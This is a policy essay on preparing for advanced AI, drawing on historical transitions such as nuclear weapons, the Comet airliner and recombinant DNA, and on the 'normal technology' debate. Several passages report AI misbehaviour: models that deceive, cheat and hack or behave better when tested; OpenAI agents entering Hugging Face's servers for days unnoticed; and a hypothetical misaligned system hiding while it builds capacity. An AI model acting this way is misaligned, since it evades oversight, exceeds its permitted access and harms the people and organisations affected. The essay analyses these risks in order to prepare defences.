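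Early rules can also favour the companies they are supposed to restrain, which economists call *regulatory capture*. Suppose mandatory testing costs $10 million per model. Testing one model would take 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion, but 10% for a rival with $100 million. Established companies also know the most about the technology, so officials tend to rely on them when writing the rules. After the June withdrawal, Anthropic said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. The companies are well qualified to do that, but they would be helping to write the standard that officials use to judge the companies' products.

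Governments can also capture the companies they regulate. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration that vets every model before release can extract concessions from developers, perhaps including limits on what their models may say. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who blocks one company's model while approving a model from a competitor, possibly one his family has invested in.

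These are good reasons to be careful about what a law contains, but weaker reasons to have no law. Congress did wait, and Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the result as case-by-case intervention without clear rules. In June 2026, officials could already hold up releases, and companies had no public standard to meet. A statute could reduce the danger of favouritism by limiting officials' grounds for blocking a model and letting companies challenge the decision in court.

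Amodei proposes a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Independent testers would examine the largest models for cyber risk, biological risk, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could block a model only for these four risks. His company would have to comply, but it might also gain if smaller rivals found the tests too expensive. However, the proposal exempts models below a compute threshold.

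Governments can make some preparations without predicting which danger will come first. A legislature can decide now who must report an incident, who receives the report at night, who may order a shutdown, and how long the order lasts before a court reviews it. Choosing which test results should trigger a shutdown is much harder, and premature rules are most likely to go wrong there. Lawmakers could leave those thresholds to an agency that updates them often, if the agency can work faster than Europe's standards bodies did and hire people who understand the models.

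## How did earlier transitions to dangerous technologies go?

Governments and companies have had to prepare under time pressure before, sometimes because of a rival and sometimes because of a fixed date. Five cases cover a wide range of outcomes: nuclear weapons, the first jet airliner, recombinant DNA, the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer, and the year 2000 computer problem. For each, it is useful to know when someone gave a credible warning, how long a binding rule took to follow, how many actors had to hold back, whether anyone could see them cheat, and who paid.

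### Nuclear weapons

In June 1945, a month before the first atomic test, scientists working on the American bomb sent a report to the Secretary of War. *The Franck Report* (1945) predicted that an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the United States revealed the bomb, unless countries reached an effective agreement. It estimated that rivals might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and about three weeks after Hiroshima.

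The scientists also explained why the lead would not last. Physicists abroad knew the basic facts, so secrecy would gain only a few years, and a country as large as the Soviet Union almost certainly had uranium. A bigger stockpile would not protect American cities either, because a rival who felt outgunned might be more tempted to strike first. They suggested exploding the bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of foreign representatives, then offering to give it up if others did the same.

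If no international agreement was possible, the Franck Report favored delaying the bomb's unveiling to extend the American head start. It acknowledged that this could fail, because without a demonstration it might be hard to win support for further work, and the country would waste the time it had gained. The scientists had urged the government to build the bomb mainly because they feared that Germany would get one first, but by June 1945 Germany appeared to have made much less progress than they had expected.

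*The Franck Report* proposed controlling uranium by either rationing the ore or tracking every pound of it. The US State Department committee's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (March 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, went further. It separated safe activities from dangerous ones and proposed an international authority to run the dangerous ones. Any national uranium plant would then break the rules, so inspectors would not have to guess what it was for.

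Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, added fixed penalties for violations and insisted that no country could use its veto to escape them, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Acheson–Lilienthal report had deliberately avoided both subjects. The United States would eliminate its own bombs only once the authority could ensure that nobody else could build one. A UN commission approved the Baruch Plan on 31 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition in the Security Council ended it.

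Historians dispute whether any plan could have succeeded. Some blame Baruch's terms. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. The veto clause, which Los Alamos National Laboratory calls onerous, would also have weakened the Soviet Union's only protection in a Security Council where it was usually outnumbered. Others think Stalin would have refused any limit. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) agrees, arguing that he was close to having his own bomb. That overstates Soviet progress, since the first Soviet test was still more than two and a half years away, but Stalin had ordered an all-out programme in August 1945. A third group doubts that the United States wanted a deal, and points out that it tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the negotiations.

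Stalin would probably have refused any terms because he had committed early to building a bomb, but Baruch's version of the plan for international control of atomic energy gave him an easy reason to refuse. Each side wanted the other to give up its advantage first, which is also the main obstacle to plans for an AI agreement between the United States and China.

The superpowers first agreed to limit nuclear testing by treaty in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban Missile Crisis and 18 years after the Franck Report's warning. By then the United States and the Soviet Union had about 30,000 warheads between them. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them. The United States had discovered the 1949 Soviet test by using aircraft to collect radioactive dust. The treaty allowed underground tests because the two sides could not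 agree on inspections to distinguish small explosions from earthquakes. Both gave up little by signing, since they could continue testing underground, and did.

### The first jet airliner

The British manufacturer De Havilland built the first jet airliner, the Comet, which began carrying passengers on 2 May 1952. In 1954 two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean, killing 56 people. Repeated pressurisation had cracked the first plane's cabin, and probably the second's.

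De Havilland had reasons to hurry. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Comet's Tale*, British planners were deeply worried that one American airliner, the DC-3, was carrying 90 percent of the world's airline passengers by 1939. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* reports that several companies were competing to offer the first pressurised jet service. The state airline, BOAC, agreed to buy Comets in January 1947, two and a half years before the first one flew.

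De Havilland tested its Comet airliner thoroughly by the standards of the time. The official inquiry, Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), records that design work began in September 1946 and that almost three years passed between the first flight and the first passengers. De Havilland designed the cabin to withstand two and a half times its working pressure, when the rules required twice, and tested it to twice the working pressure, when the rules required one and a third times. The company and its regulators believed that a cabin that passed this test would not fail from metal fatigue, the gradual cracking of metal under repeated loads.

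Engineers began to doubt this in mid-1952, just after the Comet entered service. In 1953 de Havilland repeatedly pressurised a section of cabin, which survived about 18,000 cycles before cracking at the corner of a window. The result looked reassuring because the company expected each aircraft to make 10,000 flights. But the company had already used the same section for high-pressure tests, which had slightly stretched the metal around the windows. This reduced the stress there and made the section last much longer than an ordinary cabin. The two Comets lost in 1954 had made only 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights. AI developers have a similar problem when a model behaves better in a test than in use.

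The government's lawyer opened the inquiry by citing Nevil Shute's novel *No Highway*, according to Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter*. The novel's hero predicts that an airliner will crash because of metal fatigue. The Engines of Our Ingenuity notes that Shute was a former de Havilland engineer and published the book in 1948. The novel was an earlier warning of a sort, but it was not about pressurised cabins, so 1952 is a fairer date for the first credible warning.

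A much later television documentary made the more serious claim, reported in The Times, that executives had ignored warnings about fatigue and postponed safety tests in order to be first. Former members of the design team rejected this, and the 1955 inquiry had found no negligence. The documentary relied on what it called secret letters. Without stronger evidence, the launch looks premature in hindsight rather than reckless.

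The decision to resume flights is better evidence of haste. BOAC suspended its Comet services after the first crash, on 10 January 1954. A committee judged fire the most likely cause and ordered modifications to address every cause it could think of, but it did not suspect fatigue in the cabin. Flights resumed on 23 March, although nobody knew why the aircraft had crashed. The engines from the wreck had reached the manufacturer for examination only two days earlier, and the front of the cabin had not yet arrived. The Air Safety Board told the minister that it could not rule out a cause common to this crash and one in India in 1953, but still recommended a return to normal service.

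The second Comet broke up 16 days later. Government engineers then tested a complete cabin in a water tank. They needed about seven weeks to set up the experiment, and the cabin failed after the equivalent of 3,060 flights. If they had started in January, they might have found the fault before the second crash. The inquiry did not blame anyone for resuming flights, and it published no evidence that commercial pressure was the deciding factor. Still, the airline and the government did not take the obvious precaution of waiting for the wreckage.

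According to the FAA, Britain began requiring manufacturers in July 1956 to test for fatigue on a complete cabin that they had not already used for strength tests.

De Havilland bore much of the loss. Time's *Comet on the Bench* reported in 1954 that it had suspended work on 44 newer Comets, worth $71 million. Its Comet had been the first jet to carry passengers, but when jets began crossing the Atlantic in 1958, the new Comet started only about three weeks before the Boeing 707. BOAC also lost $280,000 a week in revenue by closing its South American routes. Hansard (1958), the official record of the British Parliament, shows that the government bought 29 Comets for more than £9 million, some for tests and some for the air force. In Hansard (1956), a minister insisted that the prices were fair after an MP complained that they were too generous. In 1958, another minister spoke of a "rescue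 operation" for the company, and a company that expects a rescue has less to fear from launching too early.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape from a laboratory and infect people, and two researchers raised the hazards in *Science* in 1973. In July 1974 *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, asked scientists to put off certain experiments until somebody had assessed the danger. Time's *Doomsday* describes the two main kinds as experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The 11 signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the technique.

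Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that everyone observed the moratorium. It lasted seven months, until about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* calls the meeting contentious and gruelling, but the scientists agreed to let most of the work resume with precautions matched to its risk. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that bound the researchers it funded but not private companies.

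The halt required very little of scientists, because it covered a few types of experiment for a short time and they could work on something else meanwhile. Anyone who secretly continued would have had to publish to get credit, which would have exposed them. Commercial competition had barely begun. Genentech, the first major company based on the technique, opened in April 1976, two months before the guidelines.

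Recombinant DNA has caused no known epidemic, and the National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules within a few years as the early fears came to look exaggerated. James Watson, who signed the call for a moratorium, later argued that it had been unnecessary. The moratorium is good evidence that scientists can coordinate a pause, but much weaker evidence that the pause averted a disaster.

### The ozone layer

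In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans and refrigerators. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978, when pumps and other propellants could already replace them cheaply. Replacing them in refrigerators was harder, and the industry resisted wider limits for years.

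British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They signed just before scientists announced conclusive measurements linking CFCs to the Antarctic loss. The treaty let governments tighten the limits as they learned more, and within five years they agreed to eliminate CFCs almost entirely.

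The Montreal Protocol gave countries financial reasons to join. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, and from 1990 rich countries paid into a fund to help poorer ones switch. If a country would lose more from the trade restrictions than it would save by staying out, it was better off joining even if its neighbours refused. Large producers could also profit from the change. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and expected to sell the replacements.

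Governments can check compliance with the CFC ban by measuring the air, but this is slow. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell, and scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level around 2040. The ozone layer could withstand about six years of unreported violations, but a secret AI project in Gan's model catches up within a year.

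### The year 2000 problem

Programmers once saved memory by storing only the last two digits of a year, so some software would treat 2000 as 1900. The computer scientist Bob Bemer warned about this in print in 1971, but most organisations began repairs only in the second half of the 1990s, despite nearly three decades of notice and an exact deadline. By 1998, American regulators had set deadlines for banks to test their systems and required listed companies to disclose how ready they were.

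Millions of organisations had to prepare for the Year 2000 bug, but they didn't have to trust each other, because a company that repaired its payroll system protected itself whatever its competitors did. It could find many of the faults by setting a computer's clock forward, and the deadline was fixed.

Common estimates put worldwide spending on fixing the Year 2000 computer bug at $300 billion to $600 billion. There was no general breakdown, but some failures still occurred. For example, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them were wrongly told that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

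Sceptics such as the economist John Quiggin argue that much of the spending was unnecessary. Italy and Russia prepared far less than the United States and Britain but had few problems, as did many small businesses that made no preparations. The sceptics say repairing most systems after they failed would have been cheaper. Defenders reply that the less prepared countries depended less on computers and benefited from software that others had already corrected.

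Sceptics of the Y2K repairs are probably right that some minor systems could have been left alone, because a failure would have been easy to repair. For a power grid or a bank, the lack of major failures on New Year's Day doesn't show whether the repairs were worthwhile. For example, a $300 billion programme that removed a 10 percent chance of losing $5 trillion would save $500 billion on average, even though nine times out of ten nothing would have happened without it.

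### Which conditions went with success?

The table adds AI to the five cases. The first warning about AI is hard to date, but in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described both machines that design better machines and the difficulty of controlling them.

| Case | First credible warning | First binding rule | Who had to act | Could others see cheating? | Who paid for restraint? | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
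| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1963 test ban | Two superpowers, later others | Open-air tests yes, underground tests often not | Both superpowers, but little | Arms race, no nuclear war so far |
| Comet | 1952 | 1956 cabin rules | One maker, one main airline, British regulators | Regulators saw the tests, but the tests misled them | Maker, airline and taxpayers | 56 deaths, then safer aircraft |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | 1976 guidelines for grant holders | A small research field | Mostly, once researchers published | Researchers, through delay | No known disaster |
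| Ozone | 1974 | 1978 US spray-can ban, 1987 treaty | A few large producers, many states | Yes, but after years | Producers and consumers, with aid for poorer states | Slow recovery |
| Year 2000 | 1971 | Late 1990s | Millions of organisations | Mostly not needed | Each organisation for itself | Few serious failures, need disputed |
| AI | 1965, in outline | 2025 EU rules for general-purpose models | A few frontier companies, two leading states | Large data centres yes, new methods and small projects often not | Whoever slows down | Undecided |

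Having few actors did not guarantee success. The Comet, with one manufacturer, and the early arms race, between two states, went badly, while the year 2000 repairs succeeded across millions of organisations. Small numbers probably help when actors have to restrain each other, as they did with CFCs. Few companies lead frontier AI, but the best open-weight models are only months behind, so a deal among the leaders would need to cover more developers over time.

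Whether violations could be detected made a clearer difference. In 1963 the superpowers banned only the nuclear tests they could detect. An AI agreement limited in the same way would cover large training runs in known data centres but not algorithmic research, which may be just as important.

Cheap substitutes helped with CFCs, but AI has only partial ones. Many customers could manage with today's models if companies stopped releasing stronger ones, but a company or government that wants to be ahead of its rivals has no substitute for a better model. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and finds no substitute for AI at all. It rates AI as less favourable for coordination than those weapons on most of the eight. For example, using chemical weapons brings disgrace, while leading in AI brings prestige, and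 AI has great commercial value as well as military value. AI does better on entry barriers, which are high at the frontier, and inspectors can observe some of the computing power. These are one author's qualitative judgements, but they fit the difficulties negotiators already face.

A known date is the condition that AI most clearly lacks. Forecasts for the end of the transition period differ by years, so anyone who wants to wait can choose a later one. Repairs for the year 2000 computer bug suggest that even with a firm date, people would leave most of the work until the last few years.

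Perhaps the most important difference between these cases is how much a careful actor could lose to a rival. De Havilland could lose the jet market to Boeing, and a state without nuclear weapons could be vulnerable to one that had them. But a biologist who waited seven months lost little, CFC makers faced the same limits as their competitors, and a company that repaired its computers benefited from the repairs. In this respect, AI is much closer to nuclear weapons and the Comet. The pattern also fits Gan's model, in which companies hurry largely because speed helps them win a prize.

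### How much can five cases prove?

A pattern that fits all five cases could still be a coincidence. Suppose each case is a success or a failure, and someone compares the outcomes with ten conditions unrelated to success, each equally likely to be present or absent in each case. The chance that at least one condition matches all five outcomes is 1 − (31/32)^10, or about 27 percent. The explanation about losing to a rival might be such a match, although the models of racing are an independent reason to take it seriously.

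Whether an earlier transition went well depends on when one judges it. By 1949 nuclear control had plainly failed, but by 1963 the superpowers had agreed on a limit, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Dasdan therefore counts nuclear weapons among the cases of substantial coordination between states, while a historian of the Baruch Plan would count them as a failure.

The choice of cases matters too. Replacing the Comet with the Boeing 707 would make the arrival of jet travel look well managed. But Boeing had the advantage of going second, and it designed the 707 so that other parts could carry the load if one failed. The five cases are also famous, and people are more likely to remember a dramatic crash or a celebrated treaty than a danger that officials handled quietly.

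The historical record may also make these transitions look safer than they were, because only survivors can write it. Suppose humanity goes through ten transitions, each with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone. It would survive all ten only about 11 percent of the time, but any historian alive afterwards would count ten survivals out of ten. The absence of a nuclear war is therefore weak evidence that the risk was low. This bias does not affect the Comet airliner or the year 2000 problem, because humanity would have survived the worst outcome of either.

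AI also differs from all five because it can speed up its own development. The fastest move from public appeal to formal rules was for recombinant DNA, which took 23 months from the 1974 letter to the American guidelines. That is longer than the 18 months that the AI Futures Project allows for the whole takeoff period. Governments can move faster, as the American testing framework of 2026 showed, but they would also be regulating a technology that changes more quickly. A CFC molecule did the same damage in 1987 as in 1974, so negotiators could rely on chemistry that was 13 years old. During a fast takeoff, an AI treaty would have to cover models that did not exist when the talks began.

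## Will AI spread slowly enough for society to adapt?

An 18-month takeoff would leave little time to prepare, but some researchers don't expect a single decisive interval. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They present this as the median outcome and admit that they could be wrong.

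### Three steps at three speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three steps that forecasts often treat as one. *Invention* produces a new method, such as the large language model. *Innovation* turns it into products. *Adoption* begins when people and organisations decide to use those products and continues as they change how they work. In an example from Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and adoption means persuading law firms to use the tool. The model might improve in a month, but a firm still has to decide who checks the tool's work and what to charge clients for it.

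If adoption sets the pace, not everything has to be ready by the same date. Hospitals, banks and courts would run into their own problems at different times, and could learn from one another's mistakes.

A technology can be "normal" in this sense and still be harmful and unpredictable. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points out that the harmful effects of flattering chatbots on some users surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened. The journalist Derek Thompson notes that coal mining and meatpacking also went through a dangerous early period before regulation caught up.

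In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which also announced a new research organisation. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the timing of changes in society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They reject the belief that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, which they attribute to many AI chief executives and some of the industry's harshest critics. They also reject the opposite assumption that today's professions and rules are fixed.

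In medicine, some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, while others reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are slow but ask whether regulators could safely speed them up, for example by testing more drugs in computer simulations. They think institutions provide stability but need serious reform. They also call for much more *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, and treat alignment as only one of many defences.

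Narayanan and Kapoor take recursive self-improvement more seriously in the restatement than they did originally. They had earlier written that they didn't discuss it much because better technical design could not remove the outside obstacles to building and using powerful AI. They conceded that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI came to improve itself. Measuring progress towards that point is now the first item on the new organisation's research agenda. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed is therefore awkward for them, though they can point to AI agents' weak results in open-ended research.

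### Forty years of electric motors

The best historical support for slow adoption comes from the electrification of American factories. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan had working light bulbs by 1879, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery, according to the economist Paul David, whose account Pethokoukis (2023) discusses in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. The share rose to just over half in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929.

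*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains what factories had to change. A steam engine turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to each machine. The shafts turned all day even if only one machine was in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left the shafts and belts in place. In one Connecticut textile mill in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.

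The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Factories no longer had to support heavy shafts, so owners could build lighter, single-storey ones and arrange the machines in the order of the work. But scrapping a steam-powered factory that still worked rarely paid, so many owners waited until they needed a new one.

David and Wright (1999) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that for about three decades, American manufacturing output grew less than 1 percent a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929, the figure was more than 5 percent. They credit this partly to electricity, which regional power companies had made cheaper. The end of mass immigration from Europe had also raised wages, which gave employers another reason to reorganise.

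About 36 years passed between the first use of motors in factories, probably in 1883, and the start of the surge. If AI spread four times as fast, the delay would last nine years, longer than many forecasts of the whole transition period. If it spread ten times as fast, the delay would be under four years. Some speed-up is very likely, because a company can subscribe to an AI model in an afternoon without putting up a building. But reorganising work around the model could still take years.

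### A slow transition can also go badly

Extra years don't automatically help people, as British industrialisation shows. In *Engels' pause*, Robert Allen (2009) compared output per worker with real wages, meaning wages adjusted for the cost of living. Between 1780 and 1840, a period longer than most working lives, output per worker rose by 46 percent and real wages by only 12 percent. Wages began to catch up over the next 60 years, when they rose by 123 percent and output per worker by 90 percent.

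Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes the size of the gap. He estimates that output per worker grew 39 percent, and notes that wages grew 18 percent when adjusted with Allen's own cost-of-living index. Crafts also finds that labour's share of national income rose slightly, from about 56 percent in 1800 to 60 percent in 1860, where Allen finds a fall. Workers' living standards could have lagged on either account, because British exports such as cotton cloth became cheaper much faster than the goods workers bought.

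It is harder to say how much of this was bad management. Allen thinks technical change raised profits, which paid for the investment that eventually raised wages. Other historians blame the wars with Napoleon and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until Parliament repealed them in 1846. Bouscasse (2025) attributes the stagnation to rapid population growth, and Crafts estimates that under earlier economic conditions, population growth on that scale would have cut wages by about a quarter by 1820. Still, if the Corn Laws did even part of the damage, Parliament could have limited it by repealing them sooner, and it had decades to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect AI's harms to include inequality, as with earlier technologies in capitalist economies.

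### How fast is AI spreading?

The evidence on ordinary workplaces mostly fits their view. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan cites 2024 data showing that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Even if the upper figure had doubled every year since, it would be only 14 percent in late 2026. The IMF (2025) judged in December that AI had so far contributed only modestly to productivity. In 2026 Thompson accepted the argument about jobs, because US growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in occupations that had seemed easy to automate.

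Some important organisations are adopting AI faster than is safe. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. Averaging AI use across all working hours can hide this, because an electricity company, for example, employs a tiny share of the workforce even though almost everyone depends on it.

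AI companies have adopted their own products much faster than the rest of the economy has. According to Amodei, models already do most of the programming at the large ones. These companies face unusually few obstacles, since their staff understand the models and much of their work is already digital. They also have a lot to gain from faster research.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published by the magazine Asterisk in November 2025, set out what both sides of the debate agreed on. They defined *strong AGI* as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Until it arrived, they expected AI to behave like a normal technology. They thought automating one part of AI research would leave another part as the bottleneck, so research would speed up, but not dramatically, and that AI would not be able to work alone for long periods. A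 year later, this forecast looks too cautious about the AI companies. A near-doubling of progress is arguably dramatic, and OpenAI's agents worked together for days without proper supervision. The forecast has held up better for the wider economy.

### Dangers that don't wait for adoption

Slow adoption delays a danger only if many people have to adopt AI before it can do harm. Mass unemployment would require millions of employers to change how they work. But a misaligned model could do harm while only one AI company is running it, and a single attacker could use AI to carry out a cyberattack.

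Kapoor and Narayanan accept the point about attackers, who don't have to reorganise a large institution before using AI. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), their reply to Thompson, they say that their argument about jobs depends on slow adoption, but their argument about misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

Slow adoption of AI can make attacks worse, because defenders need to adopt it too. Suppose half of a country's 1,000 hospitals take five years to fix a security weakness. Ten criminal groups could learn to use AI within a month and search those 500 hospitals for the weakness many times before it was fixed.

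On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using software, originally designed for authorised security tests, in which AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them. They combined it with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October.

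The agents worked faster and more thoroughly than human attackers and cost little to run, but they exploited no new kinds of weakness. The NCSC thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. The attacks were also easy to detect, which may explain part of the reported rise, though later tools may be harder to detect.

Three weeks earlier, according to Martin, officials had said that exploitation was not yet rising in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. Both statements can be true, because attackers can do a lot of damage through a forgotten password or an old, unfixed flaw. The statements also partly support both sides of the debate. Known defences work, as Kapoor and Narayanan say, but many organisations have not adopted them. The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to favour attackers in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough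 to rely on. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the agency warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

The same test gives different answers for other dangers:

| Danger | Who has to adopt AI first | Does slow adoption delay it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mass unemployment | Most employers | Yes |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Companies, governments and the public | Yes |
| Seizure of power | One company or government, and perhaps its security forces | Only partly |
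| Biological attack | A few attackers | No, though laboratory work still takes time |
| Cyberattack | A few attackers | No, and slow defenders make it worse |
| Misaligned system inside an AI company | That company | No |

### Would a powerful system still have to wait?

Sceptics can reply that a dangerous system inside a data centre is a long way from controlling the world. It would need electricity, replacement chips, factories, and people or robots to do physical work. Someone planning a biological attack needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that written instructions don't supply. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a company could build strong AGI in a laboratory. They think it would have to learn through use in the real world, which would limit how fast it could develop.

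In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project answers that recursive self-improvement will produce models capable enough to make such limits irrelevant. The argument depends on the group's forecasts of how far and how fast AI will improve. Some physical limits, such as the time concrete takes to set, would remain however capable the models became.

These limits protect people only if someone notices the danger while there is still time to act. Suppose a misaligned system needed five years to build an industrial base that could run without humans. If it stayed hidden for the first four, its developers would have only one year to stop it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's servers for days before OpenAI knew. Software also has fewer physical limits than factories, and the agents got into those servers without anyone at Hugging Face choosing to adopt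 them.

Institutions are a weaker barrier when they hand over access themselves. A company that lets a model manage its computers has already given it much of the access that a hostile system would otherwise have to gain. Similarly, a government that wanted to use AI to seize lasting power would already have police, an army and tax records. The sceptics' reply is therefore strongest against a sudden takeover by a system that starts with nothing.

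### What both sides would do now

People who disagree about all of this can still support many of the same preparations. In *Common Ground*, both groups agree that nobody has solved alignment and that society should not rely on it as the only defence. They would:

- fund research on alignment, and develop controls that work even when a model is misaligned
- keep current AI from having autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions
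- require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures, and have independent auditors test models during and after training
- strengthen protection for whistleblowers, and give legal protection to outside researchers who study safety
- build enough technical expertise in government to follow what companies are doing
- watch for rapid self-improvement in secret, and get information about capabilities and incidents to the public quickly

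They also want useful AI to spread, partly because defenders learn from using it. None of these measures requires agreement on when or whether superintelligence will arrive. The ban on autonomous control would also preserve some of the barriers the sceptics rely on.

Resilience should also appeal to both sides. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend using AI to test the security of schools, hospitals and power grids, paying experts who report flaws in them, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These defences help whether an attack comes from a frontier model, an open model or a person working without AI. Funding for this work has also grown. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience.

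Money won't be enough if nobody can use it, as the backlog of unfixed software flaws suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience needs legislatures, agencies and many private organisations to work together, and that the US federal government is bad at this. This is awkward for their position because they expect slow institutions to delay AI's economic effects, but need many of the same institutions to build defences quickly.

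### Where their policies conflict

The main policy disagreement is whether governments should restrict access to capable models. Kapoor and Narayanan call a policy "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, limits people who didn't cause them, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They don't rule such policies out, but want stronger reasons for them. They regard voluntary testing before release as fairly mild, and useful if it gives defenders time. Licensing every capable model or banning open weights would go much further.

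They argue that such restrictions would not work for long. Making a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main methods for building AI are widely known, and open models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government that wanted to stop a capability from spreading would have to keep extending its controls, perhaps eventually to what researchers may publish. If one breakthrough then made training much cheaper, a country that had relied on restrictions would have few other defences. They also point to the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which it later abandoned. Encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

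*AI 2027*, by contrast, predicts that controls other than alignment will stop working as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. A hospital with excellent backups can recover from a criminal cyberattack, but backups don't help much against a system that can out-plan everyone defending against it.

The two sides could want different policies even if they agreed on how much harm a restriction would do. Suppose it would do 10 units of harm, and would prevent 100 units if AI soon outgrew ordinary defences but none otherwise. The restriction is worth adopting if the chance of AI soon outgrowing those defences is above 10 percent, so someone who puts the chance at 5 percent would reject it and someone who puts it at 50 percent would accept it. But if open models caught up so quickly that the restriction prevented only 5 units of harm, even someone certain that AI would soon outgrow those defences should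 reject it.

Restricting releases also does nothing about the danger from a model that a company uses only internally. Auditors inside the company matter more there, and both sides support independent audits. The two sides differ most over whether to limit the development of capabilities itself. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to slowing AI as the main way to keep society safe, and to protecting the status quo for its own sake.

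## What would slowing down buy, and are present commitments enough?

For years, most people who wanted to limit AI development worked outside the leading AI companies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No major developer stopped, and one signatory, Elon Musk, announced his own AI company less than four months later. By September 2026 the heads of several leading companies, including Musk, were saying that development had to slow down.

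Amodei still thinks the 2023 letter made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. He compares studying the alignment of the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can learn far more from them. He now believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. His point about 2023 is fair for alignment experiments, but it applies less to slower preparations such as new laws and biological defences, which could have benefited from extra time even then.

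### From an employees' letter to a White House accord

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by employees of frontier companies, asks for less than the 2023 letter did. It says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to pace the whole frontier. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

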